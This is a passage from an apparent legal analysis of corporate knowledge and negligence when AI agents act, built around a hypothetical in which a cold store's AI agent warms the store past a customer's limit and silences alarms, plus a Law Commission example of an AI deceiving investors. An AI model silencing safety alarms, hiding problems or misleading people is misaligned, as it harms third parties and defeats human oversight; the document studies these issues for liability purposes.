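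The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their employment. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and two others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this allowed a jury to convict it for negligently running a poor communications network. The appeals court upheld the instruction as "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide information among employees and could otherwise claim not to know what their employees collectively knew.

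The decision is narrower than many summaries suggest. The jury could add up what different employees knew to find that the bank understood its duty, but it also had to find that the bank broke that duty wilfully. It could find this if an employee had acted wilfully or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. The prosecution hardly needed to combine different employees' knowledge, because the two head tellers knew both how McDonough withdrew his money and what the bank had to report. A witness testified that one of them had chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury still acquitted both tellers of aiding the offence, and it convicted the bank but none of the individuals on trial.

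Other courts have refused to find a guilty mind by combining the knowledge of people who were each innocent. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1951), an English case about a bungalow with subsidence, the owner knew of the defects but did not make the false statement, and the agent who made it did not know it was false. The Court of Appeal found no fraud because neither man had been dishonest. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington set aside a verdict that the company had knowingly made false claims to the government, because the jury instructions had let jurors combine the knowledge of employees who might each have been unaware of what the others knew.

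*Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010), a Massachusetts case, is closer to the cold store. A nursing-home resident who was supposed to wear an alarm bracelet left the building in her wheelchair and died after falling down the front steps. The instruction about the bracelet was no longer on her treatment sheet. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter and wanted to combine the conduct and knowledge of several employees. The state's highest court refused, holding that the company had not been reckless if no single employee had been.

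Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, finds more promise in the American cases that combine employees' states of mind. He writes that in Britain and Canada a company's liability, apart from strict liability, always derives from a wrong committed by a human, which is harder to find as software takes over the work. Courts that treat the combined knowledge of many employees as the company's own can look at the whole organisation instead.

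Combining what different employees know is easiest to justify when the law requires the company to do something, such as file a report, and the people needed to do it have the information between them. It is hardest to justify for deceit and manslaughter, where the wrong depends on what someone was thinking. If ten honest employees communicate poorly, that suggests bad management, which a negligence claim already covers.

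### The German duty to organise information

In a 1996 case about the sale of contaminated land, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an organisation that does business must arrange its internal communications so that relevant information reaches the people who need it. If it does not, a court can treat the organisation as knowing what those people would have been told under a proper system.

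Under this duty, staff must record information if it seems likely, when they receive it, to matter later, and must keep it for a period that reflects its importance. Staff who later handle a related transaction must check the records if they have reason to. A seller with a soil report on file therefore cannot claim ignorance just because the salesperson never opened the file. The court did not extend an organisation's knowledge to details that nobody could have expected to matter, or to records that no one had reason to consult.

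The duty exists so that buyers are treated equally whether the seller is a person or a company. An individual seller comes to the sale with everything they know, and a company's buyer should not be worse off because the company keeps its soil reports in one department and its salespeople in another.

Of all these rules, the German one deals most directly with scattered information, and it gives companies a clear reason to fix their reporting lines. But it can treat bad filing as something close to fraud, because a court may find that a seller concealed a defect the salesperson knew nothing about. The Federal Court of Justice limited that risk in a 2016 case on intentional damage contrary to good morals, a tort under section 826 of the German Civil Code. It refused to combine the knowledge of different employees to establish the moral blame that the tort requires. The wholesaler has no contract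 with Northgate, so it would face that limit in Germany.

### The operations manager and the unread email

Northgate's operations manager knew that the agent had silenced the two earlier alarms. The job title suggests that the manager's role included supervising the agent, but the investigator needs to check the manager's actual duties and the date the manager learned of each alarm. If the manager was responsible for the agent and learned of the alarms before the day of the loss, the knowledge was clearly material.

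| Rule | Did Northgate know about the two earlier alarms? | Did it know about the 5 °C limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restatement § 5.03 | Yes, if supervising the agent was part of the manager's job | No, unless a human knew or had reason to know it |
| English agency rules | Probably, on the same condition | No |
| Directing mind | Probably not, since the manager seems to rank below those who run the company | No |
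| *Meridian* | Depends on the purpose of the law broken | No person whose knowledge a special rule could use |
| Collective knowledge | Yes, but one person already knew about both alarms | No, because no employee held any part of it |
| German duty to organise | Yes, at least in contractual dealings | Unsettled |

*Meridian* would help if, for example, a statute required the operators of medicine stores to report repeated temperature alarms. Such a law would achieve little if only the directors' knowledge counted, so a court would probably also count the knowledge of whoever supervised the alarm system. The missing entry in the risk report would not change this. Even if the manager wrote "no incidents" to avoid criticism, hiding a problem from the board falls well short of acting entirely against the company.

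Northgate knew that its agent silenced alarms, which makes a third silencing easy to foresee and strengthens the negligence claim. That does not show that Northgate also knew the alarms were genuine or that warmth would spoil the stock. To prove recklessness, the wholesaler would need evidence that the manager recognised the danger, such as an email asking whether the agent could be trusted with alarms. Punitive damages in California would also depend on whether the manager was a managing agent, meaning someone with real discretion over company policy. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the state's supreme court found that a manager in charge of eight shops was a managing agent, so someone who ran all of Northgate's operations might well qualify.

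Existing law does not treat Northgate as knowing about the 5 °C limit, because no human there knew about it. Section 5.03 starts from what a legal agent knows or has reason to know, and an AI agent is not a legal agent. Combining what employees know does not help either. In *Bank of New England*, employees between them knew every part of the reporting requirement, whereas nobody at Northgate had read any part of the email. Brady, in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, suggests extending the combined-knowledge approach to AI systems, but that would be new law.

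The German duty comes closest to covering the email. A well-organised company would not send a customer's safety limits to a mailbox that no human reads. But in the 1996 ruling, the court assumed that a person had received the information and could judge whether to keep it or pass it on. Constructive knowledge might also apply if a claimant could show that a reasonable manager would have looked in the mailbox. Wilful blindness would require proof that someone suspected such a message was there and avoided looking, and nothing in the facts suggests that.

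Petrin expects few cases in which a claim requires knowledge that no human had and the victim has no other remedy, because harm can usually be traced to a failure in design, testing or supervision. The wholesaler's case fits this expectation, because the wholesaler can still sue Northgate for negligence.

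## When only the AI agent held the information

The Law Commission gives the example of an AI system that deceives investors in messages that no employee reads. It can be hard to convict a company of lying in such a case, because section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 requires either knowledge or recklessness, and both are difficult to establish.

A prosecutor must first show that the statements were the company's own. The Law Commission assumes that they are, and a court that treated the system as the company's instrument would agree. The prosecutor must then prove that the company knew the statements were false. English law generally requires a human whose knowledge counts as the company's, but no such person knew, because the employees who might have recognised a false statement never saw one. Some offences make a company liable for a crime committed by a person associated with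 it, but here no person has committed the crime.

That leaves recklessness, which depends on whether the company was aware of the risk and whether taking it was unreasonable. The company's ignorance of a particular statement is not a strong defence by itself, since anyone who buys a language model has probably heard that it can invent facts. But a company can know that a system makes mistakes without knowing that it may learn to mislead people because misleading them works.

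Whether the risk was unreasonable depends on how the company developed, trained and deployed the system. The company has a good defence if staff read 500 test messages before launch and found nothing false, but not if they found five false messages and launched anyway. A company that tested nothing was careless, but carelessness is not enough for this offence. If the prosecutor can prove neither knowledge nor recklessness, the company has committed no crime under section 89, even though its system deceived investors into signing.

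Northgate's unread email raises the same problem in civil law. Judges and scholars have suggested several ways around it, which differ in where they locate the company's knowledge.

### The people who programmed or ran the system

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew when its software made a contract that no human saw until afterwards. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing orders on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program, which then stopped placing orders for trades between ether and bitcoin. By 19 April very few orders were left. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, and bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

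The best price on offer was 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. It came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software based its prices on other people's orders. When the software found too few orders, it used a price its programmer had chosen in advance. In 13 trades B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

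Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party merely ought to have known of the mistake but behaved unconscionably. The court therefore had to decide what B2C2 had known, and four of the five judges reasoned as follows:

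1. B2C2's software was deterministic, which means that the same input always produced the same output. It could do only what its programmer had set it to do.
2. Neither side knew about the trades in advance, so there is no point in asking what the companies themselves knew at that moment.
3. The court should therefore ask what the programmer knew. It should cover the whole period up to the contract, because someone may learn of a mistake later and leave the software running to profit from it.
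4. The test is whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the price, and was acting to take advantage of that.

B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, who was also one of its directors, had chosen the fallback price to keep the software working when there were few orders and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. The majority held that he had no relevant knowledge, so B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

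Low and Mik, commenting on the trial judgment, had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that someone else has yet to make. The majority answered that the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake. That seems right, since a person who sets a trap does not need to know who will fall into it. But this reasoning is weaker authority than it may appear, because the majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. That was enough to defeat the main version of Quoine's defence whatever Boonen knew.

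Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances of the trades, and he considered that any such trader would have seen an obvious error. He thought the use of computers should not lead to a result that human traders could not have defended. The majority rejected a similar argument by Quoine as "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to trade through software and had given up the chance to check each deal first. That is a fair reply about two professional traders, but it would be a poor one to the medicines wholesaler, which did not choose to deal with an AI agent and may not have known that one was reading its email.

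The majority's first step does not hold for an agent built on a language model. Nobody programmed Northgate's agent to choose 7 °C, and the people who trained its model had probably never heard of the cold store. *Quoine* can still be adapted, because the majority also referred to "the person running the algorithm". A court could ask whether the staff who gave the agent its mailbox knew, or should have known, that customers would send safety limits there. It might well find that they should have known, but that would not establish that Northgate knew the limit was 5 °C.

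### The information that the system held and could use

Chopra and White (2005), in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and their Principals*, argue that software knows a fact if it has ready access to the fact and can use it in doing its job. A court could then treat a company as knowing what its software knows, just as it does with what the company's human agents know. The software does not have to be conscious. Knowledge matters in law largely because someone who knows a fact can act on it, and software can act on a fact too.

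Diamantis (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of mind in *The Extended Corporate Mind*. The "extended mind thesis" holds that a mind includes anything that helps enough with remembering or deciding, even if it is outside the body. On this view, a calculator or a card file of contacts can be part of a person's mind. Diamantis applies this to companies, which do much of their remembering and deciding through computers. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*, he argues that the law must sometimes treat a company as if it "knows" what is on its servers and "intends" what its automated systems decide.

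A judge could accept the rule without accepting the philosophy, because Diamantis bases it on equal treatment in Oxford Law Blogs' *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (2019). He argues that if a company uses an algorithm to do an employee's job, a court should treat the company as having the state of mind it would have had if employees had behaved the same way. Suppose a bank's trading software buys shares using confidential information about a takeover. If a human trader had done this, the bank would have known what the trader knew. Under present law, it can say that nobody knew the information. Diamantis argues that this advantage encourages companies to automate before they have tested the software properly.

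The same rule would cover intent. Courts usually infer what people intended from what they did. If a human operator had read the 5 °C limit, raised the setting to 7 °C and silenced the alarm 51 minutes later, a court might infer that the operator meant to hide the problem. Under Diamantis's rule, it could draw the same inference about Northgate. The agent's explanation, "sensor fault", is too weak to show whether it meant to hide the problem. Much would therefore depend on the agent's behaviour over time, including during the two earlier alarms.

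One objection is that the rule could punish a company whose staff had all behaved well. Diamantis can answer that an American company can already be guilty of a crime because of one bad employee, even if its directors did nothing wrong. But that answer relies on a rule that many people consider too harsh, and in the employee's case at least one human made a blameworthy choice.

A more practical difficulty is that equal treatment does not determine which human company the court should use for the comparison. Northgate's agent both read the email and controlled the temperature. In a company run by people, a clerk might have read the email while an engineer in another building changed the setting. If the court imagines one operator doing both jobs, it will find that Northgate knowingly put the medicines at risk. If it imagines a clerk and an engineer, it will find that one honest person failed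 to pass a message to another.

### The systems that the company adopted

The Australian scholar Elise Bant would not look for anyone's knowledge, human or artificial. Her theory, "systems intentionality", holds that a company shows its state of mind through the systems, policies and practices that it actually uses. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, sets out the argument in four steps:

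1. Companies have no natural minds, so they can act only through organised ways of doing things.
2. Such a system exists for a purpose, and using it is deliberate. A court can work out what the company intended by looking at what the system does, including the steps it leaves out.
3. A company knows the main features of its system that are needed for it to work. Otherwise the system would succeed only by luck.
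4. If the company says that the result was a mistake, it must prove this.

She compares the company to a cook. Anyone watching a cook follow a cake recipe can tell that the cook means to make a cake, even if a food processor does the mixing or a helper is thinking about something else. If the cook claims to be making a cake but makes several batches of pancakes without changing the recipe, the obvious conclusion is that the cook wants pancakes.

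This theory has more judicial support than the other academic proposals. In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia dismissed an appeal by a college that had removed checks protecting students from taking on large debts for courses they could not use or did not know they had joined. As Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* explains, removing the checks was unconscionable even without evidence that the decision-makers wanted students to suffer.

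Two of the seven judges, Gordon and Edelman, separately used reasoning like Bant's to find that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally. Gordon wrote that companies "think" and act through systems. Bant says Steward and Beech-Jones arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis, but she is describing how her own theory was received, and she accepts that the court's endorsement was partial. The case also concerned one statute and a process that people had designed.

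Edelman applied the idea to systems built with the authority of senior people who control the company, while Gordon also included systems that grow out of everyday practice. Bant prefers Gordon's wider version because a company could otherwise tolerate a bad practice for years and then plead that its senior managers had never approved it. The difference could matter at Northgate if a junior engineer set up the agent's mailbox and nobody senior ever considered it.

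An AI agent chooses its own steps, unlike a recipe, which fixes each step in advance. Bant writes that code has no autonomy in making decisions, and that a company's choices show in the default settings and limits of its automated tools. This reasoning works well for conventional software, but for an agent, a court needs some way to distinguish the system's normal behavior from a rare result. Rerunning the agent could help. Northgate will find it hard to call the change an accident if the agent warms the store in 80 of 100 reruns, but will have some evidence of a mistake if it does so in only two.

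Under Bant's approach, a court could conclude that Northgate was indifferent to the safety of the stock. The company set up a system in which customers' messages went to a mailbox that no human read, and the agent could warm the store and silence alarms without approval. It left the system unchanged after the agent had silenced two alarms. It is much harder to conclude that Northgate knew the 5 °C limit, because under Bant's third step a company knows what its system needs in order to work, and an energy-saving system can work without that number.

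### A score for what the company could find out

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to define corporate knowledge so that an expert witness could calculate it. He treats a company as knowing a fact if it can establish the fact quickly and reliably. He scores each procedure the company could use, such as an AI search of its email.

A search can fail in three ways. It may miss the right document or find a wrong one (with probability *r*), the model may misstate what the document says (*g*), and the final check may pass a wrong answer or reject a right one (*v*). The chance that at least one of these happens is

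*e* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *v*)

and the score of the procedure is

*s* = (1 − *e*) / (1 + *T*/*τ*)

where *T* is the time that the procedure is expected to take and *τ* is a reference time that suits the context. A score near 1 means that the procedure is fast and almost always right. The company's score is the highest that any of its procedures achieves, and the company "knows" the fact if its score reaches a threshold, *θ*.

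Suppose Northgate could search the agent's mailbox for storage limits in two seconds, with error rates of 5%, 2% and 3%. The total error is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 9.7%. With a reference time of ten seconds, the score is 0.903 / 1.2 = 0.75. Perrier uses a threshold of 0.7 in his simulations, so Northgate would have knowledge of the limit. With a reference time of five seconds, the score drops to 0.903 / 1.4 = 0.65, and Northgate would not have that knowledge.

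Perrier then defines the legal states of mind in these terms.

| State of mind | What the company did or could have done |
| --- | --- |
| Actual knowledge | It ran a tested procedure whose score reaches a high threshold |
| Constructive knowledge | It had a procedure with a high enough score, whether or not it ran it |
| Wilful blindness | It deliberately avoided a check that was very cheap or almost certain to be right |
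| Recklessness | It relied on a procedure that it knew to be unreliable, or had never tested |
| Negligence | It could establish too few of the facts that mattered legally, weighted by importance |

His example of wilful blindness is a financial firm whose regulator has described the transaction patterns that suggest sanctions evasion. A search for those patterns would take seconds, but a senior manager tells staff not to run any new searches until the next scheduled audit. The method works well here because it shows how little effort it would have taken to find the truth, but proof that the manager was avoiding the truth has to come from the manager's instruction.

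The formula for *e* assumes that the three kinds of error are independent. They may not be, since a badly worded email is easier to miss and easier to misread. In that case Perrier would measure the total error directly. He also uses a cautious estimate of each error rate, because a short test may understate it. One way is to add √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)) to the measured rate, where *n* is the number of tests and *δ* is the accepted chance that the true rate is higher than the adjusted one.

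This correction can change the result. Suppose the two-second search gets 20 of 200 test emails wrong. At *δ* = 5%, the correction adds 8.7 percentage points to the measured 10%, giving a score of 0.68. If the search gets 200 of 2,000 wrong, the correction adds only 2.7 points, giving a score of 0.73. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but only the company that tested it more thoroughly has knowledge. Perrier can reply that a company that tests too little risks a finding of recklessness instead.

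Perrier's simulations show what the method does, but not that it is right. He invented two companies and gave both the same 62 documents. One company searched by keyword, and the other used software that searches by meaning, with a GPT-4 model to check the answers. He wrote the incriminating documents in euphemisms, such as "market harmony" for price fixing, so the keyword search was likely to miss them, and it did on two of the four tasks. On the other two, it found everything without error but still scored below the threshold. In one of these, the keyword search took 5.90 seconds and scored 0.63, while the search by meaning took 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83. A court would not hold that a company was ignorant of a fact because finding it took four seconds longer.

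The method does not fix the reference time or the threshold. Perrier suggests studying regulators' guidance and enforcement practice to set thresholds, but until someone does, each side's expert can choose numbers that suit the client. The score also measures the quality of the search, not its answer. In one of Perrier's examples, a reliable safety check finds that a medical device fails too often, and he describes this as a low score. Under his own formula, the score would be high because the check was quick and accurate, so the manufacturer would know that the device was unsafe.

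### The unread email and an unopened letter

Suppose the wholesaler had posted a letter instead, and it was lying unopened in Northgate's post room at 13:00. Courts have long had to deal with business messages that nobody read. In *The Brimnes* (1974), the English Court of Appeal held that a notice sent by telex took effect when it reached an office during business hours, although the staff did not see it until the next day. American commercial law treats an organisation as having notice of a fact from the time proper diligence would have brought it to the person handling the transaction. These rules decide when a message takes effect or who bears the risk of missing it, but they do not make the recipient dishonest.

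An email that was still on the mail server and had never reached the model was like the unopened letter, because nothing at Northgate had processed it. But if the email was in the model's input when the agent raised the setting, the system that controlled the temperature had the limit available and set the store to 7 °C anyway. The letter would be comparable only if someone had opened it, read it and then warmed the store.

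| Rule | Unopened letter | Email waiting in the mailbox | Email in the model's input at 13:00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Quoine* majority, adapted | No knowledge of the limit | At most, staff should have expected such messages | The same |
| Chopra and White | No knowledge | Knowledge, if the agent could readily look it up | Knowledge |
| Diamantis | No knowledge, if no employee has read it | Uncertain | Knowledge, as if an employee had read it |
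| Bant | Northgate knows that it leaves post unopened | Northgate knows that no human reads the mailbox | The same, though the case for indifference is stronger |
| Perrier | Constructive knowledge, if the reference time is long | Constructive knowledge, if a search scores high enough | Actual knowledge only if the agent was running a tested procedure |

Perrier's treatment of the letter again depends on the reference time. If a clerk needs ten minutes to open and read it, and makes no mistakes, the score is 0.02 with a reference time of ten seconds and 0.99 with a reference time of one day.

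The best place to draw the line is between the last two columns. Once the limit was in the model's input, Northgate had a system that could act on it, and it would be odd to treat the company as knowing less than one that employed a person to read the mail. An email that only sat on the server is no different from the letter, and negligence law already deals with businesses that do not open their post. A court that drew the line here would need to know what the model had received at 13:00, so the outcome could depend on whether Northgate saved the model's inputs.

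### Whether a company would know everything in its databases

A rule that counts everything on a company's servers as its knowledge would be far too broad. A large company may store millions of emails, and almost any fact that later matters will be in one of them. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis (2019) tries to avoid this problem by distinguishing information from knowledge. He asks whether someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has at least five dollars. Most people cannot say until they add the amounts and get $4.94, even though they had all the information from the start.

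Companies have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* describes an employee at a tax preparer who unknowingly files false returns. If a court adds together everything the firm's staff know, it could convict the firm because one part of the business innocently failed to tell another. Also including the contents of every database would make such convictions more likely.

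*Toward More Efficient Corporate Knowledge*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes Diamantis's proposal to decide whether a company knows something by considering effort and obviousness. Effort is what it would take that company to build a system that put the information in front of one employee with enough authority. Obviousness depends on what similar companies do to gather such information. Northgate would have needed very little effort, because someone could have forwarded the agent's incoming mail to the operations manager. If other cold-store operators have a person read customers' storage instructions, the limit was obvious too. The case that Northgate knew would be weaker if the limit had appeared only as a stray remark about temperature in an old attachment.

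This is a sensible test, but it is close to asking whether the company was careless. It also gets stricter every year, because AI search keeps reducing the effort needed to find a fact. A company could come to "know" things that no one there has any reason to look for. A court should therefore also ask whether anything prompted the company to look, as the German rule on organising information requires.

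### What each rule would encourage companies to do

Any rule about knowledge gives companies a reason to change what they find out. Under existing law, a company can reduce what it knows by having software do the reading. The adapted *Quoine* rule weakens that incentive, because a court would ask what the people who set up the agent should have expected. But it gives those people a reason to avoid writing down what might go wrong and to leave the agent's messages unread, since anything they learn later also counts.

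Both Chopra and White's rule and Diamantis's rule would remove most of the advantage of replacing staff with software. A company could respond by giving its agents less information, which would sometimes be dangerous. If Northgate disconnected the agent from the mailbox and had nobody read the messages instead, Northgate would know less and the medicines would be no safer. Courts could discourage this by treating the disconnection as careless, or as wilful blindness if someone suspected what the messages contained.

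Bant's approach gives companies the best reason to examine how their systems work in practice. A written policy that nobody follows is little help to them, and failing to fix a known problem counts against them. The drawback is that a company cannot easily predict how broadly a judge will define "the system". Northgate would define it as an energy-saving tool, and the wholesaler as an arrangement for storing medicines with nobody watching.

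Perrier's method could reward a company for keeping a bad search tool, since the score depends on the best procedure the company has. He avoids this in one example by counting a better fraud detector that a bank had the data and staff to build but did not. But the court must then decide what the bank should have built, and it cannot get that answer from the formula.

None of these rules would help the wholesaler much in claiming punitive damages in California. Even if a court treated the agent's information as Northgate's knowledge, section 3294 of the Civil Code would still require that someone senior was involved or gave approval, so the wholesaler would have to rely again on the operations manager and the two earlier alarms.

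## Who was careless, and how the loss is divided

The wholesaler's negligence claim does not depend on these questions about knowledge. For each defendant, it must establish a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and foreseeability. Developers, deployers and users tend to have their best defences on different elements. A developer far removed from the cold store will dispute that it owed a duty. Northgate controlled the temperature, so it would do better to argue that it took enough care.

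### Who owed the wholesaler a duty

Courts find a duty most readily when a defendant's own activity physically damages a person or property. Since *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), English courts have treated the duty in such cases as settled, without asking each time whether it would be fair. American courts have a similar starting point in section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, under which anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must ordinarily take reasonable care. Northgate controlled the refrigeration in a building that held other people's goods, so it would struggle to deny that it owed the owners a duty.

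Purely financial loss is harder to recover. Suppose Northgate's agent had sent the wholesaler a wrong delivery time and the wholesaler had lost a sale as a result. An English court would usually want evidence that Northgate had taken responsibility for the accuracy of the information and that the wholesaler had relied on it. American courts restrict such claims too. The losses caused by agents that answer email and process orders are mostly of this kind, so the cold store is a case where a duty of care is unusually easy to establish.

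The best-known American ruling on an AI developer's duty is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* explains that she sued the company, its two founders and Google in 2024, in what her lawyers describe as the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company. Under Florida law, people who create a foreseeable zone of risk must take care to reduce it. A federal judge held that Garcia had alleged enough to show that the defendants created such a zone by releasing the app to the public, and let the negligence claim go ahead. The judge assumed that her allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court examined the point.

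Character Technologies both built the app and ran it for its users. A company that only trains a general-purpose model is in a different position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applies existing English law to such developers and does not propose a special duty for them. The wholesaler would have to show that the developer should have had businesses like it in mind, and that the connection between them was close enough. That would be difficult if the developer had never heard of Northgate and sold access to a model that thousands of businesses used for many different purposes. It would be easier against a supplier that marketed the finished agent for controlling cold stores, because that supplier knew its customers would be storing perishable goods.

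Users also owe the ordinary duty of care. A tenant who tells a home agent to spend as little as possible on heating, and then leaves for a month in January, may be liable if the agent turns the heating off and the pipes freeze and flood the flat below. Anyone could have foreseen that the agent might do this, even though the tenant did not choose it.

### Where Northgate may have fallen short

A court decides whether a defendant breached its duty of care by comparing it with a reasonable company in the same position, given what that company would have known before the loss. When an AI agent causes the loss, at least six decisions are open to criticism.

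| Decision | Who usually makes it | What a court would examine | At the cold store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of tool | Deployer | Whether a simpler tool would have done the job | A thermostat with a fixed range might have saved much of the energy |
| Breadth of permissions | Deployer, starting from the developer's defaults | Whether the task needed each power | Saving energy did not require a power to silence alarms |
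| Testing | Developer before release, deployer before use | Whether the tests resembled the conditions on site | Open: did anyone test the agent with customers' messages? |
| Approvals | Deployer | Whether a human reviewed steps that nobody could undo | Neither step needed approval |
| Monitoring | Deployer, and a user who is following the task | Whether someone would have noticed a problem in time | No human read the mailbox |
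| Response to earlier incidents | Whoever learned of them | What changed afterwards | The agent kept its power over alarms after silencing two |

Northgate's position is weakest on alarms. An alarm exists to bring a human to the cold store, but the agent could silence it without telling anyone. If Northgate had scored the agent's tasks by risk before launch, as Dayos did, silencing alarms would have ranked near the top. The operations manager then had two chances to reconsider. A reasonable manager would have asked an engineer to check the sensors after the agent silenced the first alarm, and would probably have withdrawn its permission to silence alarms after the second, at least until someone knew whether the alarms were genuine.

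The change to 7 °C is easier to defend, because Northgate could argue that the store's owner should have told it about any limit stricter than the 8 °C that many medicines tolerate. The wholesaler would reply that Northgate left its mailbox to software whose only goal was to save energy. Both arguments are reasonable, so the wholesaler should not rest its case on the temperature change alone.

Other questions about the developer include whether it warned customers about known failures and whether it shipped the software with dangerous powers switched on. A user mainly contributes by setting the agent's goal. Courts expect a business to know more about its own tools than a private person does, so a private person who writes a careless instruction will get more sympathy than a business, and Northgate can expect little.

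### What an approval step is worth

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed breach as a calculation. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*):

*B* < *P* × *L*

A precaution rarely removes a risk completely, so *P* should be the amount by which it reduces the probability. Suppose Northgate could have had an employee approve every temperature change and every silenced alarm, at a cost of $30,000 a year, and that this would have cut the yearly chance of a $2.4 million loss from 4% to 1%. The expected yearly loss falls from $96,000 to $24,000:

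(4% − 1%) × $2.4 million = $72,000

The approval step costs $30,000 and reduces the expected loss by $72,000, so on these figures Northgate was careless to leave it out. The step would have covered its cost even if it had lowered the chance of a loss by only 1.25 percentage points.

The sum leaves out several things, some of which would make Northgate look worse. It includes only one wholesaler's stock. It also leaves out injury to any patient who might receive a spoiled medicine, which a court would give far more weight than the price of the drug. In Northgate's favor, the sum includes only the salary for an approval step, but if the agent has to wait until morning for permission to lower the temperature, the delay could itself spoil the stock. The reduction to 1% also depends on the employee reading each request, which becomes less likely after the first few hundred.

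Nobody has reliable figures for how often an agent ruins a cold store, so a party can get almost any answer by changing *P*. The two earlier alarms should have raised Northgate's estimate. If a reasonable manager would then have put the yearly chance at 10%, and approvals would still have prevented three-quarters of losses, the saving rises to $180,000.

The result also depends on which precaution the claimant argues Northgate should have taken. Suppose Northgate could have spent $2,000 on a fixed limit that the agent could not exceed, and that this alone would have reduced the risk from 4% to 1.5%. Northgate was clearly careless not to install it, because it would have reduced the expected loss by $60,000. But with the limit in place, the approval step would have reduced the risk only from 1.5% to 1%. That lowers the expected loss by $12,000, so Northgate could reasonably decline to spend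 $30,000 on it. A claimant should therefore look for the cheapest precaution that would have worked.

English judges weigh the same factors but seldom multiply them. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road. Batsmen had hit balls out of that ground about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been careless in ignoring such a small risk. Lord Reid added that if the risk had been substantial, he would not have considered how difficult it was to prevent. A judge who followed him would give little weight to the burden of the approval step if the risk was substantial.

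### Judging the company or judging the agent

The approaches above all evaluate people's decisions. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis proposes a negligence standard for the AI system itself, under which a court would examine what the system did.

The two approaches give different results when a careful company's agent behaves badly. Suppose a company chose a well-tested agent, restricted its permissions and watched it closely, but the agent still did something that no competent operator would have done. The company is liable if the agent's conduct is judged, but not if its own conduct is. Judging the agent's conduct may also let a company that tested nothing escape liability, if its agent behaved as well as any system could have.

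Judging the agent itself would spare the claimant much of the work of finding out what happened inside the company, but the court would need a standard of comparison. It might compare the agent with a careful human or with other agents on the market. It would also have to decide whether to look at one decision or at the agent's whole record. Suppose an agent ruins goods once in every 10,000 decisions, and human operators do so once in every 3,000. The defendant will point to the agent's better overall record, while the claimant will focus on the one failure, which may be a mistake that no attentive human would make.

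Under existing law, courts judge the company, and the Taskforce's objection to vicarious liability for software would apply here as well. The wholesaler does not need the new standard because it has enough evidence about Northgate's own decisions, but a claimant would badly need it against a defendant that had done everything sensible.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that courts need a new framework. He uses economics to ask which liability rules would most benefit society overall, and concludes that AI agents mostly resemble ordinary products. He thinks difficulties arise only with systems that are very complex or opaque, or whose benefits go largely to third parties. For example, suppose a developer earns $200,000 a year from an agent that saves the public $10 million in wasted food and causes $500,000 of damage. If the developer has to pay for all the damage, it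 will withdraw the agent, leaving the public worse off overall.

That argument has to be used carefully in court, because every developer will say that its product benefits the public and few judges will be able to check. Herbosch also stresses the difference between people who choose to rely on an AI system, such as a driver who buys an autonomous car, and people who do not, such as a patient whose hospital uses AI without telling them. The economic case for liability is strongest when the victim had no choice. The driver can weigh the danger against the price, but the patient cannot, and neither could the wholesaler, which had no say in how Northgate ran the cold store.

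Even a perfectly careful company leaves some risk with outsiders. If Northgate had introduced the approval step, the expected loss would still have been $24,000 a year, and under negligence law the wholesaler would have had to bear it. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger that agents pose to third parties. The question is fair, but it does not help Northgate, which took none of the several cheap precautions available to it.

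### Proving that the carelessness made a difference

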